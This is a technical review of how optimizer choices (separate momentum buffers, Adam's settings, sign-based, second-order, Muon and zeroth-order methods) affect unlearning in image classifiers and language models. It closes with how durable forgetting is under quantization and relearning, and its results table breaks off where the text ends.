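Many unlearning methods alternate between forget steps and retain steps. With a single optimizer, both kinds of step write to the same buffer. Zhong, Luo and Liu (2025), in *DualOptim*, proposed giving each loss its own. They write forgetting as a loss to minimize, so the forget gradient $g_f$ below already has its sign flipped, and $g_r$ is the retain gradient. The shared rule is

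$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{forget step:}\quad & m \leftarrow \beta m + g_f, & \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta m,\\
\text{retain step:}\quad & m \leftarrow \beta m + g_r, & \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta m,
\end{aligned}
$$

and the separate rule is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{forget step:}\quad & m_f \leftarrow \beta m_f + g_f, & \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta m_f,\\
\text{retain step:}\quad & m_r \leftarrow \beta m_r + g_r, & \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta m_r.
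\end{aligned}
$$

Under the shared rule, a retain step repeats 90% of the preceding forget step and adds its own gradient. The separate rule keeps forget gradients out of retain steps. It also prevents coasting, because the forget buffer is not used once the forget steps end. But if forget steps resume much later, the first one also applies the old gradients still in the buffer.

The full DualOptim method also uses Adam for the forget loss, whose gradients were much larger and more variable in the experiments, and keeps the original training optimizer for the retain loss.

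### The variance theorem

Zhong, Luo and Liu prove a result for SGD with momentum. At the same learning rate and momentum, the worst-case variance of the weights is never larger with separate buffers than with a shared one. Variance here means the spread between runs that draw different random batches. They assume that

- batch noise averages to zero and has bounded variance,
- gradients of the same loss at different steps have a correlation of at most some $\tau$, while forget and retain gradients have almost no correlation at any pair of steps,
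- both losses are smooth, meaning that a gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the weights move.

The proof adds up how much of each past gradient has reached the weights. After $k$ further pairs of steps, a forget gradient has been applied with a total coefficient of $1+\beta+\dots+\beta^{k}$ under the separate rule. Under the shared rule the sum runs to $\beta^{2k}$, because retain steps also apply the forget gradient. For $k=5$ and $\beta=0.9$ the totals are 4.7 and 6.9, and both tend to 10 as $k$ grows. The guaranteed advantage therefore comes from applying each gradient more slowly, and does not depend on conflict between the two losses, which the assumptions rule out.

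To support the assumption of near-zero correlation, Zhong and colleagues plot the cosine similarity between forget and retain gradients on images, which stays low. They measured it only with SGD, and cosine similarity within one run doesn't quite capture how the gradients vary together across runs, which is what the theorem concerns. The batch noise in the two gradients should be unrelated, because the batches are. But both gradients also depend on the current weights, which differ from run to run. To justify their smoothness assumption, Zhong and colleagues note that the forget and retain sets have similar distributions and that the two losses are usually opposites. If so, a change in the weights should push the two gradients in opposite directions.

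The result depends on the correlation between retain and forget gradients being small, and can fail otherwise. In the extreme case where each retain gradient exactly cancels the forget gradient before it, and the forget gradients are independent noise with variance 1, the long-run variance after a forget step (in units of $\eta^2$) is 5.3 with separate buffers and 2.9 with a shared one. After a retain step, it is zero with separate buffers and 2.4 with a shared one. Real gradients will be far less opposed than this.

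In language models, the similarity between forget and retain gradients is also unsteady. *DualOptim+* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured it while Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights, unlearned 10% of TOFU. Even after averaging over recent steps, the similarity swung widely throughout training. Near-zero correlation may therefore be a fair description of the average, but not of each pair of steps.

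### What the image ablation credits

In their 2025 paper, Zhong and colleagues tested the parts of DualOptim on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The task was to forget a random 10% of the training images using SFRon, a method that alternates forget and retain steps. They repeated each run with five random forget sets and compared four scores with those of a retrained model: accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, and the success rate of an attack that guesses which images were in the training data. The table averages over the four, in percentage points.

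| Optimizer | Average gap from retraining | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared SGD | 0.51 | 2.33 |
| Shared Adam | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| Separate SGD | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| Separate Adam | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Adam for forgetting, SGD for retaining | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| SGD for forgetting, Adam for retaining | 1.73 | 2.62 |

Separation alone did little for SGD, which is the case the theorem covers. The standard deviation fell from 2.33 to 2.05, which could easily be chance with five forget sets, and the gap widened. Switching to a shared Adam optimizer cut the standard deviation by almost half but also widened the gap. Separating the two Adam optimizers then halved the standard deviation again and closed most of the gap. Much of the stability therefore comes from Adam, and separation seems to help mainly when combined with it.

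The average gap overstates how closely shared SGD matches the retrained model. It compares the mean over five runs with the retrained model, so runs that forget too much can cancel runs that forget too little. Shared SGD's mean attack success rate was only 1.5 points from the retrained model's, but the standard deviation was 5.6 points, so someone who unlearns only once could get a rate much further from the retrained model's.

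Two further tests make momentum an even less likely explanation. In the first, separating only Adam's momentum buffer or only its second-moment estimate did not reduce the standard deviation (1.33 and 1.45, against 1.29 for shared Adam), but separating both lowered it to 0.63. In the second, raising the momentum of shared SGD to 0.95 lowered the standard deviation to 1.32, and raising it to 0.99 lowered it to 0.53, the lowest of all, while the gap grew to 0.67 and then 1.12. The theorem's bound, by contrast, rises with momentum at a fixed learning rate. Zhong and colleagues attribute the wider gap to slower convergence.

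The benefit varied with the unlearning method and dataset. With SCRUB, which was already stable, using two separate Adam optimizers reduced the gap from 2.33 to 0.88 but left the standard deviation at about 0.4. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, DualOptim cut SFRon's standard deviation from 1.41 to 0.44 but slightly widened the gap. These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of the optimizer changes, because the full method also used retuned settings. On CIFAR-10, for example, one of SFRon's coefficients changed from 31 to 1.

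### Language models and memory

The main language-model tests of DualOptim use two losses instead of gradient ascent. One trains the model to answer "I don't know", and the other pushes its predictions towards equal probability for every token. The tests still show what happens when forget and retain steps share a buffer.

Most language-model methods add the two losses together and take one joint step, so switching to DualOptim also means alternating between the losses. For Phi-1.5 trained to forget 5% of TOFU with an "I don't know" loss, the 2025 paper reports a combined score of 0.50 with joint steps, 0.55 with alternating steps and a shared optimizer, and 0.58 with alternating steps and separate optimizers. When the model had to forget 1% of TOFU, alternating did not help, and all the gain came from using separate optimizers.

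In a 2026 follow-up, Zhong and colleagues describe the language-model gains from DualOptim as marginal. On Llama-2-7B, scores with separate and shared optimizers differed by at most 0.3 points out of 100 across six comparisons, while alternating steps instead of taking joint ones gained 7 to 18 points. They also used the equal-probability loss to make Llama 3 forget 20 real people. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 76 to 64 after alternation with a shared optimizer, and to 37 with separate ones.

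Their replacement, DualOptim+, keeps one shared buffer for the gradients of both losses, plus a separate buffer for each loss that stores how its gradients differ from the shared one. It splits the second-moment estimate the same way. In the Llama 3 test, it kept the mathematics score at 73. Zhong and Liu co-wrote both papers, with different colleagues each time, so the follow-up is not an independent replication, and no other group seems to have repeated the image ablation.

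Separate optimizers also take more memory. At 32 bits per number, Adam's two running averages take 56 GB for a model with seven billion weights. DualOptim doubles this to 112 GB and DualOptim+ triples it to 168 GB. Versions that store the optimizer states in 8 bits need 28 GB and 42 GB, and they scored about as well in most tests. Low-rank adapters avoid most of this memory use because only the adapter weights need optimizer states.

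Alternating with one shared optimizer is therefore a sensible first choice for a language model. Separate optimizers are worth trying when results vary a lot between forget sets, as long as someone also tests general abilities such as mathematics.

### Stale momentum in supervised training

The momentum buffer contains gradients computed at earlier steps, when the model's weights were different. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, measured how these old gradients affect skills the model has already learned. They taught three small language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then trained them for 128 updates to sort news by topic. All answers were single tokens, and all training used gradient descent rather than ascent.

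After the second task, the models gave less probability to the old answer words in all 18 runs, although they usually became better at choosing between those words. Ruscio and colleagues then split each Adam step into the part from the current gradient and the part from the buffer, and estimated how each part changed the probability of the old answer words. In all 13 runs they analysed this way, the buffer lowered that probability and the current gradient counteracted the drop. In one Qwen run, the buffer's contributions added up to a loss increase of 11.2, and the current gradients offset 2.7 of that.

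Gradients one to four steps old were protective in 12 of the 13 runs, while those at least five steps old were harmful in all 13. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, gradients at least five steps old make up 59% of the total weight in a step. The harmful gradients came almost entirely from the new task, so clearing the buffer only when the task changes would leave most of the harm in place.

Ruscio and colleagues also cleared the buffer partway through the second task, scaling the next step to its original length. After 32 more updates, the loss on the old task was lower in all six Adam runs than when they kept the buffer. But much of this may reflect slower learning of the new task. When they compared Pythia models at equal progress on the new task, the difference fell from 0.127 to 0.026 in favour of clearing the buffer at one level of progress, and to 0.004 in favour of keeping it at another. They also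 note that their age analysis does not isolate staleness as the cause.

Other results from 2026 suggest that resetting the optimizer's running averages has limited effects. *STABLE* (2026), which trains an image model on 100 tasks in a row, reports that clearing Adam's averages at each task change did not prevent collapse, and accuracy ended at 0.77%. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), a small language model kept its old AdamW averages after an edit that changed its weights but not its outputs. Its final perplexity was 23.96, compared with 23.91 without the edit. Old averages seem to do little harm when the objective stays the same.

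Not updating the momentum buffer at all is more serious. In *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) randomly skipped updates to one of Adam's two averages while training a model with 60 million weights. Skipping momentum updates destabilized training far more than skipping second-moment updates. Storing the averages at low precision can also stop them from updating, because small changes round back to the old value. Topollai and Choromanska found that periodically resetting the averages helped substantially at 16 bits or fewer, and often much less at full precision.

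None of these experiments trained on negative examples. An unlearning run changes its objective whenever it moves from forget steps to retain steps, so stale gradients could do more harm there, but this has not been measured. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) advises stating whether momentum carries over or starts from zero when the training phase changes. For unlearning with a repair phase, starting from zero is the safer default.

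## Setting Adam's adaptive step sizes

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. At the default settings, the numerator averages over roughly the last 10 steps and the denominator over roughly the last 1,000. When gradients grow, the denominator still reflects the earlier, smaller gradients, so the steps become longer than the learning rate. When a bounded loss makes the gradients fade, the denominator eventually shrinks too, and the steps lengthen again. Both effects follow from the update rule, but no unlearning experiment seems to have measured either directly.

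### Steps from growing gradients

Suppose one weight's gradient grows by a factor $\gamma$ at every step, without noise or changes of sign. If the gradient is now $g$, it was $g/\gamma^k$ at $k$ steps ago. Summing the two running averages over a long history gives

$$m = \frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1/\gamma}\,g, \qquad v = \frac{1-\beta_2}{1-\beta_2/\gamma^2}\,g^2.$$

The step, in units of the learning rate, is therefore

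$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt v} = \frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1/\gamma}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2/\gamma^2}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}.$$

With a constant gradient, $R$ is 1. The table gives its value for growing gradients when $\beta_1 = 0.9$.

| Growth per step | $\beta_2 = 0.9$ | $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | $\beta_2 = 0.99$ | $\beta_2 = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.58 | 4.2 |
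| 5% | 0.95 | 1.16 | 2.24 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 1.14 | 2.35 | 7.3 |

Kingma and Ba give $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ as the upper limit on the step, which is 3.2 learning rates at the default settings. That is the right figure for a single gradient after a long row of zeros, but a run of growing gradients can exceed it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the true limit as

$$\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)(1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2)}},$$

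or about 7.3 at the default settings, which gradients reach when they grow by 11% per step. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ the limit is exactly 1. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) gives another way to see this: with equal settings, the denominator is the square root of $m^2$ plus a variance term, so it can never be smaller than the numerator.

Under descent, the same lag makes Adam's steps smaller. If gradients shrink by 1% per step and $\beta_2$ is 0.95, the steps settle at 0.86 times the learning rate. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, they keep shrinking almost as fast as the gradients, because the squared gradients fall by 2% per step while the second-moment estimate can fall by at most 0.1% per step. This suits a run that is approaching a minimum. *Watch Your Step* (2026) uses the same limit on the estimate's rate of decay in its proofs about Adam under descent.

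### How long the growth lasts

The gradient grows when the model starts to forget a memorized example. In the one-logit model, the gradient has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the answer's probability. As $p$ falls from 99% towards zero, the gradient rises from 0.01 towards its limit of 1, a hundredfold increase.

The gradients on the weights may keep growing longer. Garg and colleagues prove that large weights and gradients in the last layer can spread backwards to earlier layers. When they trained low-rank adapters with gradient difference, the growth was much stronger in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers. Adam gives each weight its own denominator, so some parts of a network could overshoot more than others.

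In a run of about 60 ascent steps on 5% of TOFU, Wang and colleagues estimated the damage to retained data at each step. The damage was greatest between steps 20 and 40, then fell to almost nothing everywhere except in the output layer. Their measure depends on both the sizes and directions of two gradients, so it does not give a growth rate, but the results suggest that the most damaging phase can end within a few dozen steps.

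A run that short limits the overshoot if Adam starts with empty averages. Adam's bias correction then makes the second-moment estimate an average over only the steps taken so far, so no long history of small gradients holds it down. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, whatever the gradients, an update can be at most 1.8 times the learning rate at step 60, 2.2 times at step 100 and 5.8 times at step 1,000.

Steps in the one-logit model also stay well below the worst case. If a step of one learning rate moves the logit by 0.01, numerical integration shows the step size peaking at between two and three learning rates, as the probability nears 50%. Long runs, and runs that load an old optimizer state, can overshoot more than a fresh run of 60 steps.

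### Measurements outside unlearning

Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, derive a first-order version of the growth formula. If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the memory times of the two averages, about 10 and 1,000 steps at the default settings, then

$$R \approx \operatorname{sign}(g)\left[1 + (\tau_2-\tau_1)\frac{d\log|g|}{dt}\right].$$

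This approximation is accurate only for slow changes. For growth of 0.01% per step, it gives 1.10, close to the exact 1.09. For growth of 1% per step, it gives 10.9, more than twice the exact 4.2.

They also measured the lag on real gradients, from a small network trained by ordinary descent to read handwritten digits. They split each weight's step into its sign, the lag term and a remainder, using only stretches where the gradient had kept its sign for 1,000 steps. The lag term made up 45% of the total at $\beta_2 = 0.999$, 27% at 0.99, and nothing at 0.9, where $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. So the lag is large in practice, at least for weights whose gradients keep their sign. Equal settings also usually gave the smoothest step sizes across six image and language tasks, although Fernández-Hernández and colleagues warn that a smoother run need not produce a better model.

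The best evidence on sudden growth comes from reinforcement learning. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, consider a gradient that was constant for a long time and then jumps by a factor $k$. On the $n$th step after the jump, Adam's step is

$$\frac{\beta_1^{n}+k(1-\beta_1^{n})}{\sqrt{\beta_2^{n}+k^2(1-\beta_2^{n})}}.$$

After a very large jump in gradient size, Adam's first step at the default settings is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the learning rate. The steps grow to a peak of 6.6 times the learning rate on the twelfth step, and are still 1.6 times the learning rate after 500 steps. An unlearning run could produce such a jump if it used one Adam optimizer for a long phase on retained data, where gradients are small, and then switched to ascent.

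Ellis and colleagues observed much smaller jumps. When they trained game-playing agents with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, the gradient norm rose by about 29% after each new batch of data. For a rise of that size, the formula peaks at about 1.3. The actual steps overshot at first, then shrank quickly because the gradients fell again.

It is less clear whether bringing $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ closer together improves results. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) cites reinforcement-learning studies in which doing so reduced collapse or instability. But Ellis and colleagues found no gain from setting the two equal on either of the two game benchmarks where they tested this.

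### How Adam undoes a fading push

If someone multiplies the whole loss by a constant $c$, the numerator and the square root of the second-moment estimate both grow by $c$. The step becomes

$$\frac{cm}{c\sqrt v+\epsilon} = \frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon/c},$$

which is almost unchanged as long as $\epsilon$ is small by comparison. Halving the weight of a forget loss that is trained alone therefore does next to nothing under Adam, apart from a short transition.

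This conflicts with bounded forget losses such as NPO, which rely on the push shrinking. If the push on every example fades by the same factor, Adam takes smaller steps at first but returns to full steps once the earlier gradients have decayed out of its second-moment estimate. The table shows how long that takes when the gradient drops suddenly and then stays constant.

| $\beta_2$ | Steps until half of full length, after a fade to 10% | After a fade to 1% |
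|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 68 | 158 |
| 0.99 | 348 | 807 |
| 0.999 | 3,495 | 8,107 |

At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, Adam's average of squared gradients has a memory of about 1,000 steps, so a fade in the gradient keeps Adam's steps smaller for several thousand steps. A 60-step run at this setting therefore keeps most of the reduction. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$, steps that a sudden fade had cut to 10% of full length would be back to about 42% after 60 steps.

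NPO's push keeps fading, and here Adam changes the long-run behaviour. Suppose that a full Adam step lowers an answer's log-probability by $\delta$. Once the answer is unlikely, NPO's weight falls by a factor of $e^{-b\delta R}$ at every step of length $R$, where $b$ is NPO's own setting. For slow fades, and leaving out momentum, the growth formula reduces to $R^2 = 1 - 2b\delta R/(1-\beta_2)$. Its solution is

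$$R = \sqrt{\kappa^2+1}-\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{b\delta}{1-\beta_2}.$$

This is constant, so the log-probability falls by the same amount at every step. With plain gradient steps, NPO lowers the log-probability only logarithmically, which was the main argument for using NPO. Adam makes the decline linear, as it is under plain ascent, but slower than plain ascent's.

With $b = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the step size settles at 0.82 times the learning rate when $\beta_2$ is 0.95 and 0.05 times the learning rate when it is 0.999. The probability then falls tenfold every 28 steps at 0.95 and every 460 steps at 0.999, compared with every 23 steps under plain ascent. At 0.999, the step size takes thousands of steps to settle, so a typical unlearning run would end before then.

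Restoring the size of shrinking gradients sometimes helps. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports that gradient norms shrank late in unlearning and slowed it down. Dividing each unlearning gradient by its overall norm, to keep its size constant, improved the results and made the method easier to tune. But the method also filters out the parts of each update that would harm retained data, a safeguard missing from setups that rely on shrinking gradients to protect the model.

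### Relative weights survive

Adam rescales the sum of all the gradients that reach a weight, so it preserves their proportions. If the forget gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its earlier size while the retain gradient stays the same, the retain gradient's influence relative to the forget gradient grows a hundredfold.

The retain gradient also keeps Adam's denominator from shrinking too far. Suppose a weight's retain gradients have a typical size of 1, mostly from batch noise, while its forget gradient fades from 10 to 0.1. The denominator falls from about 10 to about 1, so the forget part of the step falls from about 1 times the learning rate to 0.1 times. The forget gradient shrinks a hundredfold, and its part of the step still shrinks, but only tenfold. For weights that the retain loss hardly affects, the denominator shrinks along with the forget gradient, because almost all of their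 gradient comes from forgetting.

Adam also preserves the relative weights on individual examples or tokens. SimNPO and weighted ascent use these weights to change which answers dominate a batch, and dividing by a common factor cannot reverse that.

Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in forecasting in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*. They trained a small network on three sources with loss weights in the ratio 1:10:100, and the source with the largest weight converged about 50 times as fast as the one with the smallest. The disparity persisted when they matched the overall gradient norm. They used SGD, so the result supports the general argument about proportions but does not test Adam's separate scaling of each parameter.

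### Evidence that Adam helps

Adam has a clear advantage at the start of ascent. In the one-logit model, the logit falls by 4.6 as the probability drops from 99% to 50%, and by the same amount from 50% to 1%. Plain ascent takes far longer over the first half, but steps of equal length would take the same time over each. Adam's steps vary by a factor of two or three in this example, whereas the gradient varies by a factor of 100, so Adam's progress is much steadier. Adam can still step too far, because its steps are longest when the probability is falling fast. Afterwards, the step size shrinks towards the learning rate, not towards zero.

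Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, made an early comparison of optimizers under ascent. To find out which training data had shaped a model's behaviour, they used ascent to remove one dataset at a time from a language model with 125 million weights and measured how much the loss on toxic text changed. They then checked each change against a model trained without that dataset. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. In the inverse version, they unlearned the toxic text and measured the loss on each training dataset.

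| Optimizer | Unlearn the training data | Unlearn the toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| RMSProp | 0.42 | −0.23 |
| Adafactor | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| SGD with momentum | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| SGD | −0.15 | −0.10 |

Like Adam, RMSProp divides by a running average of squared gradients, but it has no momentum. It does as well as Adam in the first column, so the division seems to be what matters there. It fails in the second column, where Isonuma and Titov suspect that momentum helps by averaging the gradients, as a larger batch would.

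The poor results for SGD are harder to interpret. All five optimizers shared their other settings, and the standard learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ suits Adam but may have been too low for SGD to change the model much. The method was also unstable under Adam when the learning rate was low. The correlations measure how well unlearning traces influence, not how good the unlearned model was.

A newer comparison has a similar weakness. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose HAMU, which combines forget and retain gradients so that every step makes a set amount of progress on one of the two goals. To use it with AdamW, they convert the combined update into an equivalent gradient and pass that to the optimizer. On a small image classifier, one epoch with AdamW raised the forget-set loss more and lowered the retain-set loss more than five epochs with plain SGD.

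The image experiments used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and clipped gradients to a norm of 1, so a plain SGD step moves the weights a total distance of at most about $10^{-4}$. An Adam step moves each of the network's roughly 270,000 weights by about that much, which makes the total distance some 500 times as long. If both optimizers ran at the same learning rate, much of AdamW's advantage could come from its longer steps. AdamW's rescaling also changes the direction of the update, so HAMU's guarantee of progress at each step no longer strictly applies.

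In the DualOptim image tests, which have fewer confounders, Adam also made results steadier, though not closer to retraining on average.

Adam does not prevent the damage from gradient ascent on an unbounded loss. Chen and colleagues ran HAMU and several other methods with an Adam-type optimizer on a version of TOFU, using Llama-2-7B. After three epochs of plain gradient ascent, the loss had risen by about 105 on both the forget set and the retain set, and utility had dropped from 0.78 to zero. Gradient difference kept a utility of 0.19. The version of HAMU that guarantees progress on forgetting reached 0.91, so the way it combined the gradients made far more difference than the optimizer could.

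### Choosing $\beta_2$, $\epsilon$, warm-up and state reset

The best value of $\beta_2$ depends on the loss. With plain ascent or gradient difference, 0.95 nearly removes the overshoot in long runs and in runs that continue from an old optimizer state. Some developers already use this value to train large language models. With a bounded loss, 0.999 is better because a shorter memory would undo the fade sooner. A fresh run of a few dozen steps can keep 0.999 with either kind of loss.

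Values of $\beta_2$ well below 0.95 are riskier. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) shows that Adam's average step stays close to the gradient direction when $\beta_2$ is large, but can point against it when $\beta_2$ is small, which makes training diverge. Small batches make this worse because their squared gradients are noisier, and a small $\beta_2$ averages them over fewer steps.

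*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* found in its ablations that $\epsilon$ hardly matters in ordinary training. It matters more with a fading loss, because a gradient much smaller than $\epsilon$ gives a small step however long the run lasts. The right value depends on the size of the gradients. If a gradient of norm 1 is spread evenly over seven billion weights, each weight's gradient is about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. If that gradient shrinks a hundredfold and stays there for a long time, the step would be 0.92 times the learning rate with the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, and 0.11 times with $10^{-6}$.

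Reinforcement learning often sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$, which Ellis and colleagues explain as protection against sudden large gradients. In the example above, that value would roughly halve even the unfaded steps. The typical size of $\sqrt{v}$ is therefore worth printing before choosing $\epsilon$, and again after any change to the scale of the loss.

Clipping the gradient norm before Adam limits growth in a similar way. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) clips because gradients under plain ascent explode as the model moves away from its starting minimum. But clipping cannot make Adam's steps small. If every step is clipped, changing the threshold scales all the gradients by the same factor, which Adam cancels, so a threshold of 0.1 gives almost the same run as a threshold of 1.

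When Adam starts with empty moving averages, its first step moves every weight by the full learning rate, even if the gradient is tiny and mostly noise, as it is on a well-memorized forget set. A short warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from near zero, makes these early steps harmless. It does little about gradient growth that begins later, because the gradients grow only as the weights change.

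Lowering the learning rate towards zero at the end of training is more useful. Adam applies the learning rate after dividing by its running estimate of gradient size, so that division cannot cancel the reduction. The lower rate also limits how far the weights can move under any loss.

When a run moves from forgetting to repair on retained data, clearing only the momentum buffer leaves the large ascent gradients in the second-moment estimate, so repair steps start out far too short. If the forget gradients were 100 times as large as the retain gradients, the steps would need about 8,000 updates at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ to reach half their normal length. Clearing both averages without resetting the step counter is worse, because Adam then doesn't correct for the averages starting at zero and takes steps of up to 6.6 times the learning rate. The safe choice is to create a new optimizer, which resets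 the averages and the counter together, and then warm up for a few steps.

Such resets should be rare. Ellis and colleagues compared fully resetting Adam each time the objective changed with resetting only the counter. With DQN, another reinforcement-learning method, agents on ten Atari games reached 66% of human performance with counter-only resets, 29% with ordinary Adam, and 24% with full resets. With PPO, which changes its objective more often, full resets also did much worse than counter-only resets. A method that alternates between forget and retain steps every few updates should therefore keep its averages.

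## Choosing another optimizer: sign-based, second-order, matrix-based or gradient-free

Adam is the usual optimizer for unlearning, but there are many alternatives. Some use less of the gradient than Adam does, others add information about curvature or the structure of the weight matrices, and some never compute a gradient. The choice of optimizer affects how well a model forgets and may affect how long the forgetting lasts.

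### What each optimizer does with the gradient

signSGD keeps only the sign of each weight's gradient:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g_t).$$

signAdam uses the sign of Adam's momentum buffer instead. Either way, every weight moves by exactly $\eta$ per step, so growing gradients cannot cause the overshoot that Adam's lagging second-moment estimate allows. But the fading push of a loss such as NPO doesn't shorten the steps either. Forgetting slows only once the retain gradient or batch noise outweighs the forget gradient and decides the signs.

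Second-order optimizers use curvature as well as slope. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature and moves towards the point where the slope would be zero. In the one-logit model, this step goes in the wrong direction under ascent. Lowering an answer's probability $p$ means minimizing $\log p$, which has slope $1-p$ and curvature $-p(1-p)$ with respect to the logit. The Newton step is therefore $+1/p$, which raises the logit and strengthens the memory.

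Sophia, a cheaper second-order method, has a safeguard against this:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{m_t}{\max(\gamma h_t,\,\epsilon)},\,1\right).$$

Here $h_t$ estimates the curvature for each weight, $\gamma$ is a constant, and the clip keeps the ratio between −1 and 1. If the curvature is negative or close to zero, the small positive number $\epsilon$ replaces it. The ratio is then usually clipped to −1 or 1, so Sophia takes the same step as signAdam. The curvature in the one-logit model tends to zero as the answer becomes unlikely, so a long ascent run ends up in this regime.

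In *SOUL*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied Sophia to language-model unlearning. They built on influence functions, which estimate the retrained model's weights in a single step by dividing the forget gradient by the curvature of the original training loss. SOUL instead takes many second-order steps on the unlearning loss. This avoids relying on one large approximation, but the method no longer determines where to stop. Jia and colleagues reported better results than with first-order optimizers across several tasks. Sophia now serves mostly as a baseline for newer methods.

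Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It writes the momentum matrix as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and $\Sigma$ holds their strengths, the singular values. It then steps along $-UV^\top$, which gives every direction the same strength. Computing this exactly would take too long, so Muon scales $M$ down and repeats

$$X \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}XX^\top X$$

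a few times. Five repetitions bring a singular value of 0.5 almost exactly to 1, but raise 0.01 only to about 0.08. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon for pretraining. SOAP, a related optimizer, uses correlations between the rows and columns of the gradient to find a rotated coordinate system, and runs Adam's rule there.

signSGD and Muon are closer relatives than they look. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, describe both as steepest descent, with different ways of measuring the size of a step. Limiting the largest change in any single weight gives signSGD. Limiting how much the change can stretch any input vector gives Muon. They argue that the second measure suits transformers, which rescale the inputs to most of their weight matrices to a standard size. The argument applies to any loss,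 so it gives no protection against an unbounded one.

Zeroth-order methods use only loss values. They pick a random direction $u$, compute the loss slightly ahead and slightly behind, and estimate the gradient as

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta+\mu u)-L(\theta-\mu u)}{2\mu}\,u,$$

usually averaging over several directions. The estimate points the right way on average. But with seven billion weights and a single random direction, its cosine similarity to the true gradient is only about 1 in 80,000, so nearly all of each step is noise.

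### Two tests of whether forgetting lasts

The first test is quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write $N$-bit rounding as

$$Q(w) = \Delta\,\operatorname{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If the largest weight in a block is 0.08, the 4-bit levels are 0.01 apart. A weight that unlearning moved from 0.031 to 0.032 rounds to 0.03 either way, so quantization erases the change. Models unlearned with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, which rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization. Larger learning rates helped because they moved the weights further, but they also risked reducing the models' utility.

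The second test is relearning, a brief fine-tuning that brings forgotten material back. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), an attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model for a fixed number of steps on a small set of texts, such as part of the forget set or related public articles, then asks about the forgotten material. A control model that had never learned the TOFU facts still scored 0% on a keyword test after the same fine-tuning. The recovered material therefore comes mainly from the unlearned model's weights, not from the relearning texts.

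### Cruder optimizers often forget more durably

*Downgrade to Upgrade*, by Lang and colleagues, ranks optimizers by how much information about the loss they use and tests whether those that use less produce more durable forgetting. In an initial comparison using NPO, 4-bit quantization reversed more of the forgetting when the model was trained with Sophia than with Adam, and less with signAdam.

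The proposed hybrid alternates equal-length blocks of Adam and zeroth-order steps, ending with a zeroth-order block. The table gives results for the Harry Potter books in MUSE. Each cell shows the score before and after the test, and lower is better in the first two score columns.

| Loss and optimizer | Reciting the text, quantization | Forgotten facts, 100 relearning steps | Retained facts, 100 relearning steps |
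|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| NPO, Adam | 0 → 48.5 | 0 → 34.8 | 53.7 → 51.0 |
| NPO, signSGD | 0 → 15.6 | 0 → 20.6 | 44.5 → 42.0 |
| NPO, signAdam | 0 → 30.7 | 0 → 25.8 | 35.9 → 52.5 |
| NPO, zeroth-order | 20.7 → 16.2 | 23.9 → 16.4 | 36.6 → 21.1 |
| NPO, hybrid | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 54.8 → 38.5 |
| Gradient difference, Adam | 0 → 60.5 | 5.9 → 31.6 | 46.0 → 51.0 |
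| Gradient difference, signSGD | 0 → 36.5 | 2.8 → 29.2 | 36.7 → 49.7 |
| Gradient difference, signAdam | 0 → 23.9 | 0.5 → 26.1 | 25.3 → 51.2 |
| Gradient difference, zeroth-order | 12.3 → 11.5 | 9.2 → 4.0 | 26.8 → 11.0 |
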